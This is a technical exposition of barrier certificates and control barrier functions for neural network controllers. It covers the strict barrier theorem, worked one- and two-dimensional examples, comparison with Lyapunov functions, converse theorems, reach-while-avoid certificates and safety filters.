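# Training neural controllers together with verified barrier certificates

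## What a barrier function proves about a controlled system

A barrier certificate is a function that proves that a controlled system can never enter a dangerous state. The function assigns every state a number, which is zero or less at each permitted starting state and positive at each state to avoid. A further condition on how the number changes as the system moves ensures that it never goes from non-positive to positive. Control engineers have applied the idea to cruise control, walking robots and a NASA life-support system. Where the controller is a neural network, a second neural network can serve as the barrier function, and researchers now train the two together. Training alone does not guarantee that the few inequalities required hold at states between the training points, so the hard part is proving that they do.

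### The closed loop and its three sets

The state x of a system is a list of n real numbers that describes it completely at one moment, such as the position and heading of a car. An input u, such as a steering command, affects how the state changes, and the dynamics ẋ = f(x, u) give the rate of change for each state and input. A controller π computes the input from the current state, u = π(x). Feeding that input back into the dynamics produces the closed-loop system

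ẋ = f(x, π(x)),

in which no free choice remains. If f and π are locally Lipschitz (within any small region, the output changes by at most a constant times the change in the argument), then exactly one trajectory leaves each starting state. Networks built from the common ReLU activation, max(0, z), meet this requirement.

A safety problem adds three sets of states: the initial set, where trajectories may start; the unsafe set, which they must never enter; and the domain, which is the region under study and contains the other two. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that drives at constant speed 1 and should follow a straight line. Its state is the distance error d and the angle error θ, with ḋ = sin θ and θ̇ = −u. The domain is |d| ≤ 6, |θ| ≤ 7π/10. The initial set is |d| ≤ 1, |θ| ≤ π/16, and the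 unsafe set is every state in the domain outside |d| ≤ 5, |θ| ≤ π/2. A controller network with five hidden neurons steers the car, and a barrier network with ten hidden neurons is the candidate certificate.

The safety property covers only trajectories that stay inside the domain. In the car example, this restriction doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the unsafe states form a frame along the domain's edge and a car would have to cross the frame to get out. If the unsafe set were a single obstacle in the middle, a trajectory could leave the domain, travel around it and re-enter on the far side, and the certificate would not cover that trajectory.

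### The strict barrier theorem

Let B be a continuously differentiable function of the state. Its Lie derivative is the rate at which B changes along the trajectory through x:

Ḃ(x) = ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)),

the gradient of B multiplied by the closed-loop vector field. Computing it takes only the gradient and the vector field at the one state x. Nobody has to solve the differential equation, and the whole method rests on that economy.

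A set of states is forward invariant if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves it. To prove safety it is enough to find a forward invariant set that contains the initial set and misses the unsafe set, and a barrier function describes such a set by its sign. Zhao and colleagues use the following version of the theorem. Suppose that

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in the initial set,
2. B(x) > 0 for every x in the unsafe set,
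3. Ḃ(x) < 0 for every x in the domain at which B(x) = 0.

Then no trajectory that starts in the initial set and stays in the domain reaches the unsafe set.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some trajectory x(t) starts in the initial set, stays in the domain and is in the unsafe set at time T. Write b(t) = B(x(t)), so that b(0) ≤ 0 and b(T) > 0. Let t* be the latest time such that b ≤ 0 on [0, t*]. Because b is continuous, b(t*) = 0, and b takes positive values at times arbitrarily soon after t*. The slope of b at t* therefore cannot be negative. But x(t*) is in the domain and B(x(t*)) = 0, so by inequality 3 the slope, Ḃ(x(t*)), is negative. This is a contradiction, so no such trajectory exists.

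The argument used the initial set only to get b(0) ≤ 0, so it proves that, within the domain, the entire region B ≤ 0 is forward invariant, including states outside the initial set. It also puts no condition on Ḃ away from the zero level. B may rise and fall freely there, whereas a Lyapunov function, the standard certificate of stability, has to fall all the way to an equilibrium. The theorem extends to disturbances, such as wind or an uncertain load. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, lets f depend on an unknown disturbance and requires inequality 3 for every value the disturbance can take.

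The controller only has to be Lipschitz, but the barrier function B needs a gradient everywhere, and a ReLU network has none at its kinks. Zhao and colleagues therefore use ReLU in the controller and a smoothed variant, 0.5z + √(0.25z² + 0.0001), in the barrier network.

### A worked example, and why the inequality is strict

Take a single state variable with ẋ = x + u. Left alone (u = 0), the state runs away from zero exponentially. Let the controller be u = −2x, so that the closed loop is ẋ = −x. Let the initial set be |x| ≤ 1/2 and the unsafe set |x| ≥ 2, and try B(x) = x² − 1. On the initial set B is at most −3/4, and on the unsafe set it is at least 3. The Lie derivative is

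Ḃ(x) = 2x · (−x) = −2x²,

which equals −2 at the two boundary points x = ±1. All three inequalities hold, so B is a barrier certificate. With the controller switched off the same calculation gives +2 at the boundary, and trajectories do leave. The same B can thus be a certificate for one controller and worthless for another.

Inequality 3 cannot be relaxed to Ḃ ≤ 0, because a trajectory could then still cross the boundary. Suppose ẋ = 1 and B(x) = x³, with every x ≤ −1 as a starting state and every x ≥ 1 unsafe. The only state with B = 0 is x = 0, and there Ḃ = 3x² · 1 = 0, so the relaxed inequality holds. Yet the trajectory from −1 reaches the unsafe state x = 1 after two time units. Ḃ is zero at x = 0 because B has zero slope there, even though the state keeps moving at constant speed.

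Even *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004), which introduced the method for safety verification, states its main theorem for continuous systems with the relaxed inequality. The proof assumes that B cannot become positive if Ḃ ≤ 0 wherever B = 0, and the cubic example shows that this is false. Prajna included the example in his thesis a year later, along with two sound versions of the theorem. One uses the strict inequality. The other keeps Ḃ ≤ 0 where B = 0 but also requires the gradient of B to be nonzero there, the vector field to be locally Lipschitz and the domain to be open.

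The Lipschitz requirement also cannot be dropped. If ẋ = x^(1/3) and B(x) = x, the gradient of B is 1 everywhere and Ḃ = 0 at x = 0. One trajectory starting at zero stays there forever, but another, x(t) = (2t/3)^(3/2), leaves the set where B ≤ 0.

The strict inequality avoids both problems. Where Ḃ < 0, the gradient cannot be zero, since a zero gradient would make Ḃ zero, and the first-crossing proof does not require trajectories to be unique. This helps with a trained barrier network, whose gradient is not directly controlled. However, some safe systems fail the strict test. In the one-dimensional example, the weaker controller u = −x gives ẋ = 0. The state never moves, so the system stays safe, but the strict theorem does not apply because Ḃ = 0 at the boundary.

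### Discrete time

Many controllers act at separate time steps, and then the closed loop is a map x⁺ = F(x) from the current state to the next. There is no derivative to take. *Latent Representations* puts a bound on the change over one step instead; with the sign used here, the condition in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) reads

B(F(x)) ≤ (1 − α) B(x), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

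If B(x) ≤ 0, the right-hand side is at most zero, so B is still non-positive at the next step and, by induction, at every later step. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) states the corresponding safety theorem for systems under neural control.

The proof is shorter than in continuous time, but the inequality must hold throughout the region B ≤ 0. Checking the zero level is enough in continuous time because a trajectory has to pass through it to leave the region, whereas a discrete trajectory can jump over it from well inside. Jumps also matter when the region consists of several separate pieces, as it may for a trained network. A continuous trajectory cannot get from one piece to another without crossing the boundary, but a discrete one can, as *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier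 Functions* (2025) points out. Proving that one piece is free of unsafe states is therefore not enough if another piece contains some.

A certificate for the continuous or discrete form of a model does not necessarily carry over to the other form. For example, approximating the closed loop ẋ = −x with steps of length s gives F(x) = (1 − s)x. For s = 0.1, the function x² − 1 satisfies the discrete condition with α = 0.19. For s = 2.5, F(x) = −1.5x sends the boundary state 1 to −1.5, outside the region where x² − 1 ≤ 0, although the continuous system is safe.

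### Certificates and control barrier functions

A barrier certificate applies to a closed-loop system with one particular controller, whereas a control barrier function requires only that, at each relevant state, some allowed input keeps the system safe, so it can be defined before a controller is chosen. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) makes the same distinction for sets. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it stays in it under a given controller, and control invariant if at every state in the set some input keeps the system inside.

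The definition now in general use comes from Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. They write the safe set as h ≥ 0, so that B = −h. Let U be the set of allowed inputs and let Ḃ(x, u) = ∇B(x) · f(x, u) be the Lie derivative under input u. The condition is that

sup over u in U of [ −Ḃ(x, u) ] + α(−B(x)) ≥ 0

for every x in a set that contains the safe region. Here α is an extended class-K function, which means a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Put differently, the best available input must hold the growth of B to at most α(−B(x)). Far inside the safe region −B is large and B may grow quickly. The permitted growth shrinks to nothing as the state nears the boundary, and beyond the boundary B has to fall, which drives a state that noise has pushed out back towards safety.

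For ẋ = x + u, B = x² − 1 and α(r) = 2r, the inequality becomes 2x(x + u) ≤ 2(1 − x²). At x = 0, every input satisfies it. At x = 1/2 the input must be at most 1, and at x = 1 it must be at most −1. The controller u = −2x satisfies the inequality everywhere, as do many others.

A function can stop being a control barrier function when the input is limited. If the actuator can only deliver |u| ≤ 1/2, the smallest Ḃ any controller can achieve at x = 1 is 1, so x² − 1 is no longer a control barrier function. The smaller region given by B = x² − 1/4 still works, since u = −x holds the state still anywhere inside it. No larger interval works, because once |x| exceeds 1/2 the state diverges under any controller.

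Ames, Xu and colleagues prove that any Lipschitz controller whose input satisfies the inequality at every state keeps the safe region forward invariant. Their theorem allows the inequality to hold only on the safe region, but in that case it also needs the gradient of B to be nonzero at the boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, acknowledge that the earlier paper left this assumption unstated. Konda, Ames and Coogan, in *Characterizing Safety*, show that invariance follows without the assumption if the inequality holds on an open domain that extends past the boundary. The earlier cubic example, B = x³ with ẋ = 1, fails this stronger test because B increases just outside the boundary, where the inequality requires it to decrease.

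The condition with the class-K term also excludes very little. For a compact region with a non-vanishing gradient at its boundary, if any controller keeps the region invariant, then the function that defines the region satisfies the condition there. A control barrier function differs from a barrier certificate mainly in its quantifiers. It guarantees that some safe input exists at each state, whereas a barrier certificate for a neural controller guarantees that the network's own output is safe. With a control barrier function, the safe input must still be found, often by a small optimisation that runs while the system operates (a safety filter). Proving that a function is a control barrier function therefore doesn't show that a given network picks a safe input.

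### One argument for all time

The main alternative to a certificate is to compute reachable sets by starting from the whole initial set, enclosing all the states the system could occupy a moment later, and repeating. Zhao and colleagues note that this usually verifies safety only up to a finite time, and that the error of the successive enclosures may explode. The first-crossing proof rules out a crossing at any moment, so the same three inequalities prove safety however long the system runs.

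Prajna gives a two-dimensional case in which the difference is decisive:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂.

Trajectories start in a disc of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 0), and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 0.4 around (−1, −1). The initial disc contains the saddle point (√3, 0), an equilibrium from which nearby states drift away. The closer a trajectory starts to this point, the longer it stays nearby, with no upper limit on the delay. A forward reachable set computed up to any finite time therefore misses what some trajectories do later. A polynomial B of degree four proves that no trajectory ever enters the unsafe set, because Ḃ ≤ 0 everywhere and the zero level set of B separates the unsafe disc from all the trajectories.

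The barrier function B still has to be found. Prajna proved a converse theorem that, under reasonable technical conditions, every safe continuous system has a barrier certificate. That certificate may not have low degree or be representable by a network of a given size, so a failed search is weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

### From polynomials to neural networks

The underlying mathematics goes back to the 1940s, when Mitio Nagumo characterised invariant sets by the direction of the vector field at their boundary. Others rediscovered the result several times, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues recount. In 2004, Prajna and Jadbabaie added a way to search for a barrier function by computer, including for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas,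 2007) extended the method to random systems, where the certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set.

The search uses sum-of-squares programming. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative. Deciding whether a given polynomial is non-negative is NP-hard in general, but deciding whether it is a sum of squares is much easier. A polynomial p is a sum of squares exactly when there is a positive semidefinite matrix Q with p(x) = Z(x)ᵀ Q Z(x), where Z(x) lists the monomials up to half the degree of p. Semidefinite programming, a branch of convex optimisation, can find such a Q efficiently.

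To find a certificate, one writes B as a combination of monomials with unknown coefficients and turns each inequality into a sum-of-squares requirement. Suppose the initial set is where g(x) ≥ 0 for some polynomial g. The solver looks for a polynomial σ such that both σ and −B − σg are sums of squares. On the initial set, σg is non-negative, so −B ≥ σg ≥ 0 and therefore B ≤ 0. The conditions on the unsafe set and the Lie derivative are handled in the same way, and a single optimisation produces all the coefficients. In the saddle-point example, a six-by-six matrix Q proves that Ḃ ≤ 0, and anyone can check Q without trusting the search that found it.

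The one-shot search is limited to barrier functions with Ḃ ≤ 0 on the whole domain. Imposing the condition only where B = 0 would multiply the unknown coefficients of B by those of an unknown multiplier, and the problem would no longer be convex. Prajna handles this by fixing one group of unknowns, solving for the other, and alternating. In a three-dimensional hybrid example, three rounds raised the disturbance that the certificate could tolerate from 0.005 to 0.625 and then to 1. However, this alternation can get stuck at a poor solution.

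For a fixed degree, the computation needed for the search grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, and the method handled the NASA life-support model, which has ten continuous variables and six discrete modes. But Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that sum-of-squares methods generally apply only when the dynamics, the control inputs and the barrier function are all polynomial, and that success typically depends on a careful choice of monomials. One can approximate a non-polynomial vector field and treat the error as a disturbance, or introduce new variables. For example, setting y = eˣ turns the equation ẋ = eˣ into ẏ = y². But a neural controller made of ReLU or tanh units puts a non-polynomial function in the control loop, and replacing it with a polynomial plus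 an error term makes the result more conservative.

A neural barrier function removes the restriction on form. It works with dynamics of any kind, and adding neurons lets its zero level take more shapes. But it loses the older method's most attractive feature, which is that a sum-of-squares solver produces the function together with the matrices that prove its inequalities. Gradient descent produces only the function, so the inequalities have to be checked separately. Vertovec and colleagues identify this check as the main computational bottleneck, with a computational load that depends on both the size of the network and the dimension of the system.

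## How safety certificates differ from stability certificates

Many methods for training and checking neural certificates have one version for barrier functions, which prove safety, and another for Lyapunov functions, which prove stability. Both kinds of certificate constrain the Lie derivative of a function of the state, but they do so in different parts of the state space. This affects which systems have a certificate and how hard it is to learn one.

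### Where the function has to fall

An equilibrium is a state at which the closed-loop system stays at rest. We shift the coordinates so that it lies at the origin. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it. A Lyapunov function V proves this by satisfying conditions on a region around the origin.

| | Lyapunov function V | Barrier function B |
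|---|---|---|
| Sign | V = 0 at the origin, V > 0 elsewhere in the region | B ≤ 0 on the initial set, B > 0 on the unsafe set |
| Decrease | V̇ < 0 at every state in the region except the origin | Ḃ < 0 at the states in the domain where B = 0 |
| Conclusion | Nearby trajectories converge to the origin | Trajectories from the initial set avoid the unsafe set while they stay in the domain |

The Lyapunov function V has to decrease throughout the region because stability depends on where trajectories end up. If V̇ were zero along a closed curve away from the origin, a trajectory could circle there forever. Safety depends only on whether trajectories cross the barrier function's zero level.

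### Safety without stability

Consider a planar system in polar coordinates,

ṙ = r(1 − r²), θ̇ = 1.

The state circles the origin at constant angular speed. Its radius grows when r < 1 and shrinks when r > 1, so every trajectory except the one resting at the origin approaches the circle r = 1. Such an isolated closed orbit is a limit cycle. Let the initial set be r ≤ 1 and the unsafe set r ≥ 3/2, and take B = r² − 2. Then B is at most −1 on the initial set and at least 1/4 on the unsafe set, and

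Ḃ = 2r · r(1 − r²) = 2r²(1 − r²),

which equals −4 where r² = 2. So B is a strict barrier certificate. Yet the origin is unstable, and no Lyapunov function for it can exist. Inside the unit circle B actually rises, at a rate of up to 1/2, and the barrier theorem permits this.

A trained controller can also keep a system safe without bringing it to its target. Zhao and colleagues simulated their first verified controller for the car from d = −1, θ = −0.19. The car stayed within the safe bounds of ±5 but had a large distance error for all 60 time units. Training with a larger margin on the unsafe set reduced the error, but it still settled above 0.5. They then added two loss terms, one pushing the closed-loop speed ‖f‖ below 0.001 at the target state and the other pushing it above 0.05 at sampled states more than 0.1 away. With these terms, the car converged well in simulation.

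These extra terms are a heuristic, however, and satisfying them does not prove stability. The limit-cycle system satisfies both, since its speed is zero at the origin and at least r everywhere else, yet its trajectories move away from the origin.

### From a Lyapunov function to a barrier certificate

Conversely, a Lyapunov function V can be used to build a barrier certificate by setting B = V − c for some level c > 0. Where B = 0, V equals c, so the state is not the origin and Ḃ = V̇ < 0. The sublevel set V ≤ c is therefore forward invariant, provided that it does not touch the edge of the region where the Lyapunov conditions hold. Otherwise, a trajectory could leave that region while V was still decreasing. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) proves the invariance under this condition. B is a barrier certificate if the sublevel set also contains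 the initial set and does not intersect the unsafe set. The earlier certificate x² − 1 for ẋ = −x comes from V = x² and c = 1.

A suitable c exists only if the largest value of V on the initial set is smaller than its smallest value on the unsafe set. This can depend on the choice of Lyapunov function. For example, the trajectories of ẋ = −x, ẏ = −y run straight to the origin. Suppose the initial set is a disc of radius 1/4 around (2, 0) and the unsafe set is a disc of the same radius around (0, 1). The Lyapunov function V = x² + y² reaches about 5.1 on the initial disc and drops to about 0.6 on the unsafe one, so no level separates them. Another Lyapunov function, V = x²/9 + 4y², stays below 0.82 on the initial disc and above 2.2 on the unsafe disc, so c = 1 works. Training a network only for stability does not favor the second function over the first.

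For some safe sets, no single function can certify both safety and stability. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (Mestres and Cortés, 2024) studies control Lyapunov-barrier functions, which are positive on the unsafe set and can be decreased by some input at every safe state other than the target. No such function exists if the unsafe set has a bounded connected component, such as a single obstacle in open space. Roughly, trajectories that start behind the obstacle must go around it on one side or the other, and under a continuous controller, some trajectory starting on the dividing line does neither. Using separate functions for stability and safety doesn't always help, because at some states every input that decreases the stability function may violate the safety function's inequality.

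### A safe system with no strict certificate

A mass on a frictionless spring obeys ẋ = y, ẏ = −x, and its trajectories are circles around the origin. If the initial set is r ≤ 1 and the unsafe set is r ≥ 2, the system is safe but has no strict barrier certificate.

Suppose B were one, and let S be the region B ≤ 0. S contains the initial disc and lies inside r < 2, so it is bounded. On its boundary B = 0 and Ḃ < 0. The gradient of B is therefore nonzero there, the boundary consists of smooth closed curves, and n = ∇B/‖∇B‖ is the outward normal. The vector field crosses the boundary at the rate

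f · n = Ḃ/‖∇B‖ < 0,

so it points strictly inward everywhere and the total flow out of S is negative. By the divergence theorem, that total equals the integral over S of ∂(y)/∂x + ∂(−x)/∂y, which is zero. This is a contradiction. Put physically, the flow would have to squeeze S into a smaller area, while a rotation preserves area.

Closed orbits also explain why the limit-cycle system has a certificate and the oscillator has none. If Ḃ < 0 everywhere on the zero level of B, that level cannot meet a closed orbit. A trajectory that enters B < 0 along such an orbit must leave again to return to its starting point, and Ḃ cannot be negative where it leaves. The circle r² = 2 avoids the limit-cycle system's only closed orbit, but closed orbits fill the oscillator's plane, so any zero level there meets one.

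The oscillator can still be proved safe. *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) uses the non-strict version of the conditions, with Ḃ ≤ 0 on the whole domain, and the function x² + y² − 2 satisfies it because energy is constant. But a small change to the dynamics makes the system unsafe. Adding 0.001x to the first equation and 0.001y to the second makes the radius grow like e^(0.001t), so a trajectory from r = 1 reaches the unsafe set after about 693 time units.

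### What the converse theorems guarantee

A converse theorem states that every system with some property has a certificate for it. For stability there is even a formula. Let ω be a function that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, and let φ(t, x) be the state at time t of the trajectory from x. Then

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ ω(φ(t, x)) dt

adds up ω along the whole future of the trajectory, and it falls at exactly the rate ω(x). For ẋ = −x and ω = x² it gives V = x²/2. Liu builds on the result that if the origin is asymptotically stable and the integral converges near it, V is continuous and is the only solution with V(0) = 0. Differentiability needs further smoothness and a stable linearisation at the origin.

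The literal converse is false for safety, as the oscillator shows, so every converse theorem needs an extra assumption. Prajna and Rantzer assume that some function strictly decreases along trajectories at every state of a compact domain. A safe system then always has a non-strict barrier certificate. The assumption holds if every trajectory leaves a neighbourhood of the domain within some fixed time. It fails if the domain contains an equilibrium, where every Lie derivative is zero, or a limit cycle, where the function would have to return to its starting value. Mestres and Cortés regard the assumption as too restrictive for many systems of interest. If the system has a globally stable equilibrium, one can take the domain to be a band between two levels of a Lyapunov function, provided the band contains the initial and unsafe sets. The Lyapunov function then satisfies the assumption.

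*Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (Ratschan, 2017) assumes robustness instead. A system is robustly safe if, for some δ > 0, it cannot reach the unsafe set even when its velocity deviates from f by up to δ at every moment. If a system with smooth f is robustly safe, the closures of the initial and unsafe sets are disjoint, and the set of safe states is bounded, then a strict barrier certificate exists. The oscillator is not robustly safe, but the limit-cycle system is, because at r² = 2 its state moves inward at speed √2 and a weaker disturbance cannot push it across that circle.

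The proof starts from the set S of all states that the disturbed system can reach. A trajectory of the undisturbed system crosses the boundary of S at most once, since otherwise a small disturbance could push a state out of S. The proof therefore defines B(x) near the boundary as the time until the trajectory through x crosses into S, with negative values once it is inside. B falls at a rate of exactly 1 along each trajectory but may not be differentiable, so Ratschan replaces it with a smooth approximation and extends that to all states.

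The resulting function B satisfies stronger conditions than the theorem requires. There is a constant m > 0 such that Ḃ < −m wherever |B| ≤ m, and B is bounded away from zero on the initial and unsafe sets. A smooth neural network that approximates B and its gradient closely enough therefore satisfies the strict conditions too. The theorem gives no estimate of how large that network must be.

Nor does it produce a controller. Mestres and Cortés give an example with a control barrier function, for the disc x² + y² ≤ 10, in which no continuous controller is safe. The radius in their system shrinks when the product

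((u − 1)² − (x − 1)) · ((u + 1)² + (x − 2))

is negative. On the disc's boundary, the safe inputs lie around u = −1 when x < 1 and around u = 1 when x > 2. For x between 1 and 2 they form two separate intervals, and no continuous function of the state can get from one to the other. A neural controller with the usual activations is continuous, so it must fail somewhere. The example relies on the input entering nonlinearly. For control-affine systems, where the dynamics are linear in the input, a Lipschitz safe controller does exist if the safe region is compact and the barrier inequality holds strictly on its boundary.

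### Consequences for learning

The margin in the Lyapunov inequality shrinks to zero near the equilibrium. For ẋ = −x and V = x², the verifier has to confirm that −2x² is negative, but at x = 0.001 it is only two millionths below zero. A solver that resolves only differences above 0.001 cannot confirm the inequality for |x| < 0.022. The SMT solver dReal (a program that decides whether a logical formula over real-valued variables has a solution) encloses values in intervals to allow for numerical error. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) explains that dReal may therefore return a counterexample close to the origin even if the inequality is true.

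Earlier work left out a small ball around the origin, which leaves convergence inside the ball unproved. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* rewrites the local inequality using the mean value theorem, so the check can include the origin. Two later methods treat the region near the origin separately from the rest. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) builds a quadratic term into V that guarantees a strict decrease in some neighbourhood of the origin, then verifies the rest around the training points. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) uses an analytic bound on an inner ball and a nonlinear solver on the shell around it.

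The same difficulty arises in training. Suppose a network learns V by matching V̇ = −ω, with an error of at most δ everywhere. However small δ is, V̇ may be positive where ω is smaller than δ. Liu therefore requires V̇ to exceed −ω(x) by at most qω(x), for a fixed q < 1, which gives V̇ ≤ −(1 − q)ω(x). He also constructs, for any chosen δ, an error that stays below δ but whose integral is infinite along every trajectory converging to the origin.

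A strict barrier tolerates some error if its zero level is closed and bounded, because the continuous function Ḃ then has a largest value there, and that value is negative. In the limit-cycle example this value is −4, so any uniform error below 4 in computing Ḃ does not change the conclusion.

A barrier is difficult to train because its zero level moves. The region for a Lyapunov condition can be fixed before training starts, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on guaranteed bounds over such a region. The states that matter for a barrier depend on the barrier network's current weights, so they change with each update. Since samples almost never fall exactly on the zero level, Zhao and colleagues penalise a non-negative Ḃ at sampled states in a belt |B| ≤ 0.01 around it. For the car, they sampled a grid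 of 256 by 256 points, with a spacing of about 0.05 in the distance error. If B has slope 1, the belt is 0.02 wide, so stretches of it can pass between grid points. Multiplying B by ten leaves it equally valid as a certificate but makes the belt ten times narrower. An update can therefore lower the loss without improving the controller, by moving the zero level into a gap between samples.

Requiring Ḃ ≤ 0 on the whole domain would fix the set of relevant states in advance, but it can shrink the certified region. *Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares* (2018) compares this condition with a relaxed one that lets the state approach the boundary from well inside the safe set. In a two-dimensional example, the relaxed condition certified a much larger region. The control barrier function inequality, with its class-K term, is a relaxation of this kind.

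### Reaching a goal while avoiding the unsafe set

Many tasks combine safety with arrival, but few need convergence to an exact point. A spacecraft that docks with another has to get into a small goal region in finite time. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use a certificate for this purpose in discrete time. Let x⁺ = F(x) be the closed loop. A function V is a reach-while-avoid certificate if there are thresholds α > β and a decrease ε > 0 such that

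1. V(x) ≤ β for every x in the initial set,
2. V(x) − V(F(x)) ≥ ε for every x outside the goal set with V(x) ≤ β,
3. V(x) ≥ α for every x in the unsafe set.

V must also have a lower bound ψ, which a continuous network on a closed and bounded set of states always has.

To prove that the certificate works, take a trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, … from the initial set, and suppose that none of the states before step t is in the goal set. By condition 1, V(x₀) ≤ β. Condition 2 then applies at x₀ and gives V(x₁) ≤ β − ε. This is again at most β, so the condition applies at x₁ as well, and by induction

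V(x_t) ≤ β − tε.

The left-hand side is at least ψ, so t is at most (β − ψ)/ε. The trajectory must therefore reach the goal within that many steps. V is at most β at every state up to and including the arrival. Since β < α, none of these states is unsafe, by condition 3.

For example, let F(x) = x/2, with initial set |x| ≤ 1, goal |x| ≤ 0.1 and unsafe set |x| ≥ 2. The function V = |x| with β = 1 and α = 2 satisfies conditions 1 and 3. Outside the goal, V falls by |x|/2 per step, which is more than 0.05, so ε = 0.05 works. This guarantees arrival within 20 steps, and the slowest trajectory needs four. If the goal were the single point 0, no positive ε would work, because the decrease approaches zero near that point. Giving the goal some width removes the numerical problem that Lyapunov functions have at the equilibrium.

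The time bound can be very loose. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the value Mandal and colleagues chose for their spacecraft, the certificate allows ten million steps for V to fall by one unit. The proof uses the gap between α and β only to keep V above β on the unsafe set. The gap creates a buffer of states outside the unsafe set that no trajectory from the initial set enters on its way to the goal.

The decrease condition does not apply inside the goal set, so the guarantee ends once a trajectory reaches the goal. In the example, one could change F to send every goal state to x = 3. All three conditions would still hold, but each trajectory would become unsafe one step after reaching the goal. This is acceptable if the task ends at the goal, as when a spacecraft docks. Otherwise, one can also require that V(F(x)) ≤ β for every goal state x with V(x) ≤ β. The region V ≤ β is then forward invariant, so the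 system stays safe for all time, and any trajectory that leaves the goal returns to it within the same bound on the number of steps.

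## The case for training the controller and the certificate together

A barrier certificate applies to one closed-loop system, so the search for it depends on how the controller is produced. Engineers can train a controller for its task and then look for a certificate. They can also learn a control barrier function and use it to correct another controller's commands. A third option is to train the controller and the barrier function together, so that training can adjust either one when a condition is violated.

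### Certifying a finished controller

The first arrangement keeps training and proof apart. The engineer trains the controller with whatever method suits the task, often reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation, guided by a numerical reward), and then searches for a certificate B, which is the only unknown left. *Neural Barrier Certificates Synthesis of NN-Controlled Continuous Systems via Counterexample-Guided Learning* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach and uses sum-of-squares programming to check the certificate. If the search succeeds, the certified controller is exactly the one the engineer tuned and tested.

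If the search for a certificate B fails, the engineer cannot tell from the failure what caused it or how to improve the controller. The closed loop may be unsafe, in which case no certificate exists, because by the barrier theorem a certificate implies safety. But the network for B may also have been too small or badly trained.

Fixing the controller can also prevent a proof even when the controller is safe. For example, the frictionless oscillator with an added input, ẋ = y, ẏ = −x + u, with initial set r ≤ 1 and unsafe set r ≥ 2, is safe under u = 0 but has no strict certificate. With the slightly different controller u = −0.1y, it has the certificate B = x² + y² + 0.1xy − 2. B is at most −0.95 on the initial set and at least 1.8 on the unsafe set, and its Lie derivative, −0.1x² − 0.1y² − 0.01xy, is negative everywhere except at the origin. A search that keeps u = 0 can't find this controller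 and certificate.

### Filtering another controller's commands

A safety filter takes the command u_nom(x) of a nominal controller, which may be unsafe, and replaces it with the nearest input that satisfies the control barrier function inequality:

minimise ‖u − u_nom(x)‖² over u in U, subject to ∇B(x) · f(x, u) ≤ α(−B(x)).

When the dynamics are linear in the input u and the limits on u are also linear, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every control step.

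The main advantage is that the proof no longer involves the nominal controller. That controller can be a network too large for any verifier to handle, and the engineer can retrain it without a new proof. The safe region can also be larger. Any set that is forward invariant under one controller is also control invariant, so the largest region that a control barrier function can describe is at least as large as the region for any single controller.

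*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with an ideal safety filter, the best filtered policy performs as well in the long run as the best safe policy. The filter uses the largest set of states in which some policy can stay safe forever. It passes every action that keeps the system in that set and replaces every other action with one that does. A safe policy goes through the filter unchanged, so the best filtered policy performs at least as well as the best safe one. It cannot perform better, because a filtered policy only executes safe actions. A reinforcement learning algorithm that converges to the optimum in the filtered environment therefore finds the best safe behaviour.

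In experiments by Oh and colleagues, a simulated car drove to a goal between pillars or circled inside a square wall. One filter accepted an action only if a simulated fallback manoeuvre could then bring the car to a safe stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on either task, and the final reward matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training. A second filter, which relied directly on a learned estimate of the safe set, allowed some violations. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that computing a perfect filter by dynamic programming does not scale beyond about six state variables.

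An imperfect filter can spoil a good controller, and so can a perfectly valid one that the controller was not designed for. Let a point robot in the plane have velocity u, with the origin as its target and u_nom = (−x, −ky) as its nominal controller. The unsafe set is the inside of the disc of radius 1 around (3, 0), so B = 1 − (x − 3)² − y² works as a control barrier function. At (4, 0), on the far side of the disc, the nominal command is (−4, 0), straight into the obstacle. The nearest permitted input is zero, and the robot stops. At a nearby boundary point, at a small angle φ from the x-axis as seen from the disc's centre, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the disc. The robot slides along the edge with

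φ̇ ≈ (4 − k)φ.

With a nominal gain of k = 1, the filtered system moves away from the dead spot, around the disc and on to the target. With k = 5, it returns to the dead spot and stays there, even though the unfiltered controller is stable for both gains. Only changing the nominal gain fixes this.

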